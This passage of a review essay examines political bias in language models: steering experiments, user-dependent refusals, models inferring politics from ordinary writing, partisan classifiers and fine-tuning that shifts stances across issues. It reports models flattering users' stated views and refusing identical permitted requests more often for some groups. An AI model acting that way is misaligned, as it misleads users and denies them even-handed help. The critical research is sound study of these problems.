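For the prompt "A politician", the picture's composition stayed much the same. Pushes to the left gave the person a softer, more relaxed expression, and pushes to the right gave a stiffer posture and a more severe face. The prompt "Hillary Clinton" produced larger changes when pushed at a strength of 100 in each direction. The push to the left showed Clinton under bright spotlights, surrounded by a crowd, in the high-collared Zhongshan suit that Westerners associate with Mao Zedong. The push to the right darkened the colours and put Clinton in a heavy black leather jacket.

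The direction came from the votes of American politicians, but a strong push left produced Mao-style clothing, so it seems to have affected the model's associations with communism as well as with the Democratic Party. This is useful evidence that a political direction can affect details the prompt never mentions, such as clothing and lighting. But both prompts were about politicians, and the pictures are examples rather than a measured sample. It is also debatable whether a leather jacket is right-wing, and Zhang calls the picture authoritarian, which is different from conservative. Steering pictures of a kitchen or a family holiday would better test spread to non-political topics.

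### Other languages

A direction learned in English can affect answers in other languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, built a direction for Llama 3.1 8B from 2,560 labelled English texts. They used the difference between the two sides' average activations. This method had produced a poor detector of party in Tam's study, but a direction can be useful for steering without being the best one for classification.

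The researchers altered 256 heads at a strength of 25 and gave the model the 62 statements of the Political Compass. The answers moved towards the intended side in English, for all 11 wordings of the question, and also in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This suggests that the model uses some of the same political information in several languages, although the questionnaire reflects a Western idea of left and right.

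Steering also made some answers unusable. When Gurgurov and colleagues pushed the model towards the liberal side in Turkish, the average number of refusals and irrelevant answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8, more than half of the questionnaire. The Turkish shift in that direction therefore depends on the minority of statements that the model still answered properly. In English, the same push produced an average of only 1.4 unusable answers.

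### Steering as a way to reduce bias

If steering can give a model a political leaning, steering it the opposite way might remove one it already has. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested this on models from Mistral and DeepSeek in English, Urdu and Punjabi. It compared a method that alters one layer with one that combines directions from five layers and adds the result to all five.

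The combined method reduced bias by about 50% on social questions but by less than 5% on economic questions. The single-layer method reduced bias on economic questions by 28% to 30% at best and had little effect on social questions. Neither method worked well on both, which is a problem for anyone hoping to make a model neutral with one adjustment.

The measure of bias is also crude. Nadeem and colleagues counted listed progressive words, such as "equality" and "justice", and listed conservative words, such as "traditional" and "heritage". The bias score is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum. An answer with three progressive words and one conservative word scores (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. An answer with no listed words scores 0, so steering could appear to reduce bias by making answers vaguer.

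Ordinary words can also distort the score. "Growth" and "innovation" count as right-leaning on economic questions whatever the sentence is about, so advice on growing tomatoes could be scored as support for free markets. The researchers also used a classifier to measure agreement with political statements, and in Urdu it likewise showed both models moving closer to neutral. They did not test whether reducing a model's political leaning through steering makes its music or travel recommendations more balanced.

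### What steering shows about cause

Steering is an experiment because the researcher changes the activations while keeping the prompt and the model's weights the same. If the answers then differ reliably, and random pushes don't have the same effect, the change along that direction caused the difference. A probe can detect information that the later layers don't use, but a steering effect like this shows that they do use it. The evidence from several models is good enough to establish this for political prompts, but Tam's five questions only make it more likely for non-political ones.

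However, a direction can have an effect when a researcher forces a change along it but little effect in ordinary use, partly because the forced change can be much larger than any that ordinary text produces. Gurgurov and colleagues scaled their change by the natural variation along the direction, so a strength of 25 moved each altered head by 25 standard deviations. Ordinary text would rarely move a head by more than three or four.

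Such extreme activations can mislead researchers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common ways of altering activations and found that all three produced values outside the model's natural range. Some of these departures are harmless because the later layers do not respond to them. Others activate pathways that the model does not normally use, so the altered model may behave as the researcher predicted for reasons unrelated to how it usually works. Grant and colleagues argue that a successful intervention is therefore weaker evidence about the model's normal workings than it seems, though they do not argue that the methods are invalid.

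Tam concludes that later training disconnected the political direction from the model's ordinary output, which is another reason for caution. If steering merely reconnects it, the relocation answers show what the model can be made to do but are little evidence of the advice it normally gives. Tam also argues that models infer users' politics and adjust their answers accordingly, but steering at layer 18 doesn't test this, because no user's politics were involved.

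Ablation, which removes the political signal a model normally produces, would come closer to ordinary use. If a model recommends Portland but stops when the signal is removed, the signal was probably contributing to the recommendation. Tam reports ablation results only for political prompts. The simplest next step would be to repeat the relocation question with the political signal set to its average value and count how often the recommended cities change.

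## Political effects observed in everyday tasks

Even without steering, language models can guess people's politics from posts on other subjects, and some change their answers or refuse more requests depending on the user's politics. Text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, can also pick up a political leaning from their training data. Most of these effects are modest, and they are clearest on subjects close to politics. There is less evidence about everyday subjects such as sport and music, and the main finding about sport comes from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

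### Guessing politics from ordinary writing

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on writing from two websites. On Debate.org, where members argue for or against a proposition, 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats had posted 22,265 arguments. Members had sorted the debates into 23 categories, such as politics, religion and music.

Reddit users do not declare a party, so the researchers inferred one. They labelled as Republicans 1,000 people who had posted well-received comments in the forum r/Conservative, and did the same for Democrats with r/democrats. They then collected up to 100 recent comments from each person, excluding those in the two partisan forums, and combined each person's comments from the same forum into one text. Five of the researchers checked the labels by guessing the party of 50 commenters and were right 85% of the time on average, so the labels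 are probably sound. However, people who declare a party or win approval in a partisan forum may reveal their politics more than most people do.

The results are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of success. Precision is the share of people labelled Republican who really are Republicans. Recall is the share of all the Republicans whom the model labelled correctly. The score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

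Suppose there are 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, and the model labels 80 people Republican, 60 of them correctly. For Republicans, precision is 0.75 (60/80), recall is 0.60 (60/100), and F1 is 0.67. F1 for Democrats is 0.73. The researchers averaged the two F1 scores, which gives 0.70 here. Random guessing would score about 0.5. When the groups are equal in size, the average is usually close to the share of people the model labels correctly, which is 70% in this example.

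The models also rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Taking the majority of only the highest-confidence guesses was usually the best way to judge a person overall. The table shows GPT-4o's scores, where "general" means every category except politics.

| Website | One general text | One person, general texts | One person, political texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.750 |
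| Reddit | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.829 |

A single non-political text reveals little about its author's politics, but several together reveal more. When the researchers scored the Reddit data in five separate parts, the result for one person's general texts fell from 0.799 to 0.689, presumably because each part contained fewer texts by that person.

Much of the signal is simple enough for older methods to find. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on four-fifths of the Debate.org data, scored 0.612 on single general texts, about the same as GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o needed no labelled examples, which suggests it had already learned the associations in its original training. This makes political profiling much easier, because anyone who can write a prompt can attempt it.

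### Which subjects give people away

On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 on religion, 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health. It did worse on sports, music, fashion and films. The ranking of categories was similar for both models and both websites, so it probably reflects the subjects themselves.

Lee and colleagues found that a category's score on Debate.org correlated with how closely its language resembled that of political debates (0.57) and with how much its posters overlapped with the people who debated politics (0.63). GPT-4o therefore guessed best in the categories closest to politics. In the science category, "climate" was among the words associated with confident guesses, while "space" was associated with unconfident ones. In health, "abortion" was associated with confident guesses and "foods" with unconfident ones.

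Democrats and Republicans used some of the most revealing words, including "abortion" and "minimum wage", about equally often. For those words, the model must have relied on what people said about the subject, which is closer to recognising an opinion than to associating a non-political preference, such as liking lattes, with a party. Other words fit the idea of a political association better. In Reddit's car forums, for example, Democrats mentioned "EV" and the electric-vehicle maker Rivian much more often than Republicans did.

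The general categories also contained political texts. GPT-4o had sorted the Reddit forums by their descriptions, and it put r/climateskeptics under science and r/MarchAgainstNazis under society. The researchers trained a classifier on half of the users to recognise political texts, then used it to remove such texts from the other half's general categories. After this, GPT-4o's score for one person was 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit, still much better than chance.

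The filter separated political texts from others with an F1 of 0.80 on Debate.org but only 0.67 on Reddit, so some political posts probably remained in the Reddit results. The Debate.org result is more trustworthy, although many of the texts behind it are still arguments about subjects such as religion. Sports and music would better test whether tastes alone reveal a person's politics, and the models did worst in those categories.

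### Refusals that depend on the user

Lee and colleagues told the models to guess. The evidence of spread would be clearer if a model guessed without being told to and then treated the user differently. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, looked for this in GPT-3.5's refusals.

Each conversation began with a short biography of an invented user, which GPT-3.5 itself had written. Some users declared their politics, while others gave their age, sex or ethnic background, or said which American football team they supported. The user then made a request that the model sometimes refuses. Thirty requests were for a left-leaning argument or proposal, 30 were for a right-leaning one, and 45 were for "censored" information, such as how people cheat on tests. GPT-4o judged whether each response did what the user wanted, so a polite change of subject counted as a refusal.

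Declared politics had a large effect on the political requests:

| Request | Conservative users refused | Liberal users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was much more willing to argue for a position when the user was likely to agree with it. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user.

GPT-3.5's overall refusal rates for the censored requests, which were not political, did not differ significantly between conservatives and liberals (p = 0.18). This is evidence against a simple form of spread in which a model is more likely to refuse one side whatever the request. But the difference varied significantly from one request to another. GPT-3.5 seems to have refused conservatives more often on some requests and liberals more often on others, and these differences largely cancelled out.

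Politics may not explain those differences, because there were only five biographies for each side and they contained other details about the person. Li and colleagues also compared separate sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. The refusal rate for censored requests differed significantly between sets, but the rate for political requests did not. Incidental details in a biography can therefore affect whether the model explains how people cheat on tests. The same problem weakens the finding that GPT-3.5 refused censored requests from women more often than from men.

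### The football fans

To find out whether GPT-3.5 treated other groups as if they were liberal or conservative, Li and colleagues devised a measure called guardrail conservatism (guardrails are the restrictions that make a model refuse). It starts with a list of how often the model refused each request from a given user. It then compares that list with the average list for declared conservatives and the average list for declared liberals:

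guardrail conservatism = (correlation with the conservatives' list) − (correlation with the liberals' list)

If the refusals a user received correlated at 0.70 with those conservatives received and at 0.85 with those liberals received, the user's score would be −0.15. A group's score is the average of its members' scores. The score depends on which requests the model refuses, so a group does not score as conservative just because it receives many refusals.

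The scores matched American voting patterns fairly well. They rose with age, and men scored higher than women. White users scored highest of the four ethnic groups and Black users lowest. Among five Hispanic users, the Cuban American scored −0.054 and the others between −0.212 and −0.280. This fits the tendency of Cuban Americans to lean more Republican than other Hispanic Americans, but the comparison depends on a single Cuban American biography.

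The football result is the most relevant to non-political tastes. Across National Football League teams, guardrail conservatism had a correlation of 0.42 with the share of Republicans among a team's real fans (p = 0.02). GPT-3.5 treated supporters of the Dallas Cowboys, who have one of the most conservative fan bases, much like declared conservatives. The users had not stated their politics, and no one had asked the model to infer them.

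A correlation of 0.42 means that the fans' politics account for about 18% of the variation between teams, so most of it has other causes. Region is an obvious one, since a biography that mentions Dallas or the Midwest gives the model a clue unrelated to football. Li and colleagues offer some evidence against a purely geographical explanation. New York and Los Angeles each have two teams, and in both cities the team with more Republican fans also had the higher score. However, chance alone would produce this result in both cities one time in four.

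GPT-3.5 refused every kind of request most often when the user was a Los Angeles Chargers fan. It refused these fans 5% more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans when they asked for censored information, 7% more often for right-leaning requests and 10% more often for left-leaning ones. Politics is unlikely to be the reason, because a model that inferred the fans' politics should have been more willing to help with one side's arguments. Other associations with the team's name or city may explain the refusals.

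The football correlation is also weak evidence about non-political requests, because 60 of the 105 requests behind the score were political. It is best read as evidence that a non-political fact about a user can change the answers to political questions. Researchers could test whether the effect extends to other subjects by recalculating the correlation using only the censored requests.

### Newer models

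Recent models still adjust to a user's declared politics, but not always by refusing. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one of 2,700 user biographies, then asked them questions from national election surveys. They analysed refusals in the models that refused at least 1% of the time. The table gives the results for two current models and the older Llama 3.1 8B.

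| Model | Liberal users refused | Neutral users refused | Conservative users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |

For GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the gap between liberal and conservative users was at most five percentage points. GPT-3.5 refused both liberals and conservatives when they asked for the other side's arguments, whereas in the table, conservatives got more refusals even though all users asked the same questions. This may be because the models avoid stating views the user would dislike, and more of their views would displease conservatives than liberals, but the study did not test this.

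When the models did answer, their answers shifted towards the user's stated ideology. On a five-point scale, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by about 0.6 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.7 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.1 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. Those traits might matter more if these models inferred politics from identity as readily as GPT-3.5 seemed to. A user's football team would presumably have a small effect too, though Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not include sports.

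The study also tested another indirect clue, the user's choice of words, using pairs of questions that differed only in terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Switching to the other side's term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three commercial models. The average effect was largest for questions about Gaza and smallest for immigration. Part of the effect may come from the terms' meaning rather than their political associations, because some of the terms make a factual claim ("illegal" asserts that someone has broken the law).

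Refusal rates also depend on how researchers set up the conversation. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy* reports that refusals were rare across 13 models and absent when the user gave only an opinion.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had models play a political role in some conversations. In those conversations, the user's stated identity explained about 4% to 15% of the variation in the models' stances.

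Results outside the United States are just as uneven. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes how assistants from six developers responded to questions about Catalan independence. One assistant answered 56% of the questions from strong supporters of union with Spain but 5% from strong supporters of independence. Another answered most questions from everyone, usually after the user had pressed it, but its average position ranged from 1.74 for the strongest unionists to 9.81 for the strongest supporters of independence. A third assistant refused nearly everyone. A left-right scale would not capture these differences, because the dispute is about a national border.

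Some models also seem to treat a user's background as a clue to their politics. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave more liberal answers to factual questions from Hispanic, non-binary and female users than from white or male ones, and more conservative answers to older users. The models were also less likely to tell older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms. This difference in medical advice may not be political, since stereotypes about age could produce it without any inference about the user's politics.

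A chatbot's memory can carry political information from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) stored a user's views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes either in ChatGPT-4o's memory or in its custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican-sounding user, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic-sounding one.

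This setup is closer to ordinary use than a biography at the top of a prompt, because the user had not mentioned politics in the new conversation. But the researchers chose the questions to bring out differences in worldview, and the one in the paper's title is about climate policy. Eight questions are too few to separate a political effect from ChatGPT's normal variation. Asking for recipes or holiday plans many times under each set of memories would be a much better test of spread to non-political topics.

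### Classifiers trained on slanted examples

Before chatbots became common, researchers usually trained a separate classifier for each task. Studies of these classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, but they have an advantage over most chatbot studies because the researchers controlled some of the training data and could see what happened when they changed it.

Guo, Hwa and colleagues (2020), in *Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology*, studied programs that find tweets about immigration or gun control. A common shortcut is to ask experts for keywords and treat any tweet that contains one as a relevant example. The researchers found that 49 of 63 such keywords leaned towards one side in tweets by people who followed only Hillary Clinton or only Donald Trump in 2016. "Gun reform" leaned towards Clinton's followers, while "gun free zone" and even "gun control" leaned towards Trump's.

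Three kinds of detector trained on examples from only one side's keywords showed some of the slant in those examples, but not all of it. With left-leaning keywords for gun control, the training examples had a lean of 2.08 on a scale where 0 is balanced, while the tweets the detectors selected had a lean of 0.82 to 0.94. The slanted examples also made the detectors less accurate. When a detector based on the language model BERT was trained on examples from all the keywords, about 83% of the tweets it selected were relevant, compared with 59% when it was trained on examples from the right-leaning keywords.

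Guo and colleagues tried to remove the slant by adding a second classifier that guessed each author's political side, then adjusting the detector to make that guess harder. Webson and colleagues used similar competing classifiers on word vectors. The method generally reduced the lean, but its effect on accuracy varied. One detector's accuracy on gun control fell from 74% to 31%, while BERT's rose from 79% to 87%. Each figure is based on only 100 tweets judged by people, so the rise could be chance, but the fall is too large for that. Both subjects are political, so the study shows how a slant in the examples affects political classification, but not whether it reaches other topics.

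### Partisan pretraining

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made four versions of RoBERTa, a small language model related to BERT, by training it further on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They then fine-tuned every version on the same examples of hate speech and, separately, of misinformation, so any consistent difference between the versions must come from the partisan text.

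The extra training could change the model's answers to a political questionnaire. Training on left-leaning Reddit moved its score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most of the other shifts were small.

The versions were almost equally good at detecting hate speech overall, but their scores differed more for hate speech aimed at particular groups. The table gives the scores out of 100 for five of the ten groups.

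| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones were slightly better at detecting it against white people. Feng and colleagues say the right-leaning versions also did better for men, but the version trained on right-leaning Reddit had the lowest score for that group. Most of the gaps are only one or two points. A platform that checks millions of posts might still notice a gap of that size, but the results by group have no margins of error, so the table does not establish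 that each difference is real.

The effect can reach text that is not about politics in the usual sense. For example, one joke in the dataset accuses priests of abusing children. The right-leaning versions identified it as hateful towards Christians, but the left-leaning versions and the original RoBERTa did not.

The pattern for misinformation was similar. The left-leaning versions were stricter with false statements from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse. For example, the left-leaning versions accepted a statement by Bernie Sanders about the price of water in Flint, Michigan, which the dataset marks as false, while the right-leaning versions rejected it. The left-leaning versions rejected a statement by Donald Trump about record crime, and the right-leaning versions accepted it.

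Differences in vocabulary and subject matter between partisan sources may explain the models' apparent bias towards their own side more simply than differences in opinion do. A model trained on many left-leaning forums may have seen more discussions of what counts as racist, and so recognise more kinds of racist remark. Training models on texts that cover the same subjects in the same vocabulary but express opposite opinions would help to separate the two explanations.

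Feng and colleagues found that combining the partisan versions improved the results, from an average of 87.2 to 90.9 for misinformation detection. They attribute the gain to the variety of perspectives. But combining several models often improves accuracy anyway, because their mistakes partly cancel out. A fairer comparison would be with a combination of models trained on politically neutral text.

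### A sentiment model that disliked the government

Sentiment analysis rates how positive or negative a text is, not its political leaning. Researchers use it to compare news outlets or track public opinion, and a model that reacts to politicians' names could distort such work. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) found that a Polish model built by their own laboratory reacted this way. The model had learned to predict the emotion ratings that twenty annotators, all psychology students, gave to 10,000 social media texts.

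The researchers gave the model only the names of 24 politicians. The scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 out of 100, although a name alone should be neutral. Party and gender together explained about two-thirds of the variation. Politicians from Zjednoczona Prawica, the right-wing coalition then in government, had the lowest scores.

To look for the cause, the researchers removed the 459 training texts that named these politicians (under 6% of the total) and retrained the model. The table shows how many points higher each opposition party scored than the governing coalition, after accounting for gender.

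| Opposition party | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Konfederacja (right to far right) | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Koalicja Obywatelska (centre) | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Trzecia Droga (centre right) | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Nowa Lewica (left) | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The gaps shrank but did not disappear. Some indirect mentions remained, including tweets about the late president Lech Kaczyński, the twin brother of the governing party's leader. The model was also based on RoBERTa, which may have learned associations with these names before it was trained on the ratings. The study did not test a model retrained after removing 459 randomly chosen texts, which would show how much the scores shift for unrelated reasons.

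Plisiecki and colleagues think the annotators' politics influenced their ratings. Fifteen of them later answered two questions about their views. All supported gay people's freedom to live as they wish, but they were divided over whether the government should reduce income differences. Hostility to the government would fit the results better than a left-right leaning. Nowa Lewica should have scored highest if the annotators had simply favoured the left, but the far-right Konfederacja scored twice as far above the government as Nowa Lewica did.

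The researchers also considered whether people had written more negative things about the governing party. They rejected this explanation because the average rating of the texts that named a politician explained little of the variation in the scores. But the annotators produced those ratings, so if they had marked down texts about the government, the averages should have been lower too. The retraining is good evidence that the texts with politicians' names caused much of the bias, but not that the annotators' politics did.

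### When chatbots do the classifying

Researchers now often have a chatbot sort or grade texts instead of training a classifier. This avoids the need for thousands of human ratings, but the choice of chatbot can affect the results. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three models to grade the political stance of written answers. Each pair of graders agreed on whether an answer was for, against or neutral between 61% and 72% of the time. For the open models' answers, a change in terminology reversed the stance in 20.5% of pairs of answers according to one grader's labels, compared with 7.8% and 8.4% for the other two. The average shift in stance was similar for all three graders, so averages are safer to rely on than counts of reversals. These disagreements may not be political, since one grader may label answers neutral more readily than another. Zhang's steering experiments on Llama 2 are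 more direct evidence that a political leaning, at least a strong one, can affect classification.

A chatbot may also refuse to classify a text. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to take on an identity, such as a Black person or a Christian, and then gave them harmless classification tasks. The models refused 1.4% of the time when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but 14.7% when rating how offensive a text was. Refusals to rate offensiveness fell from 87% in Llama 2 13B to 0.1% in Llama 3.2 3B. In Google's Gemma models, refusals rose from 0.2% in Gemma 7B to 13% in the later Gemma 2 9B.

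The identities belonged to the model rather than the user, and none was political. Repeating the experiment with liberal and conservative users would show whether a user's politics affects a task as ordinary as comparing two sentences.

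## Training on one political issue and testing on others

Fine-tuning a model on one-sided answers about a single political issue usually shifts its answers on other political issues in the same direction. For example, training on about 1,000 right-leaning answers about race was enough to move GPT-3.5 from left to right on guns, immigration and the economy. This does not show that the same training would affect non-political answers, such as music recommendations or holiday plans. Researchers have looked for the parts of a model responsible for the spread between political issues, and have reduced it by about a third by keeping some of them fixed during training. It is unclear whether those parts are specifically political.

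### Six issues with two sides

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled demonstration in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They started with Pew Research survey questions on six issues: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They then had GPT-4 write about 1,000 new questions on each issue, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question, and told it not to name the political side it was writing for. For example, one question is about whether buying any gun should require a licence. The left-leaning answer makes a comparison with driving licences, and the right-leaning answer cites the Second Amendment.

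They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, both now obsolete, on answers from one side of one issue, then tested the models on all six issues. They used GPT-3.5 to find training questions that also covered the other issues, and removed those questions.

However, the tests still included the questions removed from training. A question about whether the criminal justice system treats Black people fairly concerns both race and crime. If it appears in the crime test, a model trained only on race has already learned something close to the answer. Some of the measured spread may therefore be ordinary learning about the trained issue.

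### The bias score

GPT-4 labelled each answer left, right or neutral. A left-leaning answer counts as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a right-leaning one as 1, so the average is simply:

bias score = (share of right-leaning answers) − (share of left-leaning answers)

If 70% of a model's answers are left-leaning, 10% right-leaning and 20% neutral, its score is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. If training changes the shares to 20% left-leaning and 60% right-leaning, the score becomes 0.4, a shift of 1.0. The largest possible shift is 2, from entirely left-leaning to entirely right-leaning. Three human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels fairly well (about 0.7 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

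A model can score near zero even if few of its answers are neutral. Before training, Llama 2 scored −0.02 on immigration, but 50% of its answers were left-leaning, 48% were right-leaning and only 2% were neutral.

The table shows how training on race affected GPT-3.5's scores on the other five issues, calculated from the shares that Chen and colleagues report.

| Issue tested | Before training | After left-leaning answers on race | After right-leaning answers on race |
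|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | −0.80 | 0.83 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.78 | −0.94 | 0.84 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.85 | −0.96 | 0.45 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | −0.84 | 0.78 |
| Science | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.35 |

The shifts to the right are larger, partly because the model started on the left and had little room to move further that way. Science, which includes questions on subjects such as animal testing, is the least partisan of the six issues and had the smallest shift to the right. This would be consistent with the spread weakening on less partisan topics, but all the science questions were meant to reveal a political leaning.

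Llama 2 shifted less than GPT-3.5 and did not always move in the direction of its training. After training on right-leaning answers about immigration, it moved slightly to the left on guns, from −0.06 to −0.25, and hardly at all on science. Chen and colleagues illustrate their article with the same two issues, immigration and guns, showing a model that moves right on both. GPT-3.5 did so, reaching 0.64 on guns.

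### What the test asked for

Some models moved further on an untrained issue than on the trained one. After training on right-leaning answers about race, Llama 2 scored 0.51 on race and 0.68 on the economy. Many of the training answers labeled right-leaning were mild, and GPT-4 rated 44% of those on race and 64% of those on science as neutral. Yet after training on the science answers, GPT-3.5 gave right-leaning answers to 91% of the questions about guns.

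The test instructions may help explain this, because they required the model to give an answer reflecting "a distinct political ideology" and to state its position clearly. Neutral answers were allowed, but a model without the one-sided training still had to choose a side much of the time, and the training may mainly have taught it which side to choose. The results are therefore good evidence that one-sided training changes the position a model takes when someone asks for one, but weaker evidence that it changes the answer given to a user who only wants to know how a gun licence works.

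American parties bundle their positions on guns, race and taxes, so it is also misleading for Chen and colleagues to call the issues "unrelated". They acknowledge that their definitions of left and right are specific to the United States. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, observe that most earlier research on political bias in language models divided politics into just left and right. In a country where the parties combine these positions differently, training a model on one issue might shift its positions on the others less, or in another direction.

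### Fewer examples and diluted examples

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on smaller sets of answers about gender and sexuality, then tested it on the economy, immigration and race. After training on only 100 left-leaning examples, its scores on the economy and race were close to −1, and its score on immigration fell to about −0.7. Another 400 examples made little difference. Training on 100 right-leaning examples also shifted its scores on the economy and race a lot, but almost didn't change its score on immigration, which moved right gradually as the researchers added more examples.

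In practice, a developer would usually mix a few partisan examples into a much larger set. To imitate this, the researchers combined 1,000 partisan answers with 52,000 general-purpose examples from the public Alpaca dataset, so about 2% of the training data was partisan. The model's scores still shifted substantially. Training on the Alpaca examples alone also moved the model to the left, so the right comparison is with that Alpaca-only model, which the researchers included.

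This experiment shows that 1,000 partisan examples still have an effect when mixed with a large number of other examples. It does not show that 2% is enough regardless of dataset size, because 2% of a 1,000-example dataset would be only 20 examples, far fewer than the researchers tried.

Chen and colleagues also compared four models of different sizes and concluded that larger ones are easier to shift. The evidence is weak, because the models differ in much more than size. Only the two versions of Llama 2 shared their training data, and the larger one shifted less. They attribute that to the fact that it started further left.

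### A change of position or only of style

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the tests. A fine-tuned model might have learned the style GPT-4 uses for conservative answers, including frequent use of phrases like "individual responsibility", and GPT-4 might then have graded answers on every issue as more conservative because they contained those phrases. This would change the scores even if the model had learned only the style.

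Chen and colleagues checked this with the 62 human-written statements of the Political Compass. They first scored the answers with the questionnaire's own method, which depends on whether the model agrees with each statement rather than how partisan its answer sounds. Models trained on left-leaning answers moved towards the libertarian left, and those trained on right-leaning answers towards the authoritarian right, whichever issue they were trained on.

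The researchers then repeated the grading with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from another company. The table gives the range of shifts across the six trained issues.

| Model | Left-leaning training | Right-leaning training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.52 to −0.71 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.35 to −0.65 | 0.63 to 0.89 |

For GPT-3.5, these results make it unlikely that style is the only explanation. Llama 2's shifts to the right are much less convincing. The smallest, 0.03 after training on race, could come from a single answer changing from left to right.

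The questionnaire's two scales, economic and social, are also too broad to show which of the untrained issues shifted. Its scores can change even when fine-tuning isn't meant to affect a model's politics. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as summarization and classification had a significant effect on scores, although some of the texts were political. That effect can't explain why left-leaning and right-leaning training moved the same model in opposite directions, but it does make the difference between the two trained versions a better measure of the political training's effect than either version's distance from the original.

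### Searching for the neurons responsible

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Jiayi Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same questions and answers to study what changes inside a model. They hypothesized that some neurons affect a model's position on every political issue, while others affect only one. (A different Zhang conducted the steering and photograph experiments described earlier.)

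A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers each layer computes after its attention heads run. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of them. This method examines each neuron separately, while the political directions found with probes combine many numbers.

The researchers studied four models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. For each issue, they made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of every model, or 12 versions per model. They gave both versions for an issue the same question and the same answer, and recorded every neuron's activation at each token of the answer. A neuron's activation difference score is:

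score = √(average of (right version's activation − left version's activation)²)

Suppose an answer had only two tokens. A neuron's activations are 0.2 and 0.5 in the left version, and 0.3 and −0.2 in the right version. The differences are 0.1 and −0.7, and their squares are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The score is the square root of that average, 0.5.

The researchers then selected the neurons with the highest scores for each issue. They called a neuron "general" if it was selected for all six issues. General neurons made up about 4.35% of the models' neurons, and issue-specific ones about 0.65%. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is roughly 20,000 general neurons and 3,000 issue-specific ones, most of them in the top layers. In the version published in 2026, Zhang and colleagues place the neurons in the middle and later layers.

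To test whether the neurons affect answers, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They gave a political question to a right-leaning version of the model and recorded the activations of the chosen neurons. They then gave the same question to the original model and replaced only those neurons' activations with the recorded ones as it wrote each token. If the answer moves to the right, the copied activations caused the change.

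Copying the general neurons moved Llama 3.1 8B to the right across the issues. Copying the neurons for one issue moved the model much more on that issue than on the others, where it shifted slightly. The researchers report a similar pattern for the other three models.

### Whether the neurons are political

The two percentages add up to 5%, the cut-off Zhang and colleagues used to select neurons. They interpret this total as the political share of the model, but a 10% cut-off would have made that share larger without any change in the model.

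The overlap is more informative. About 87% of the neurons selected for an issue were also selected for the other five (4.35 out of 5). Six random selections of 5% of the neurons would almost never share even one, so chance can't explain the overlap.

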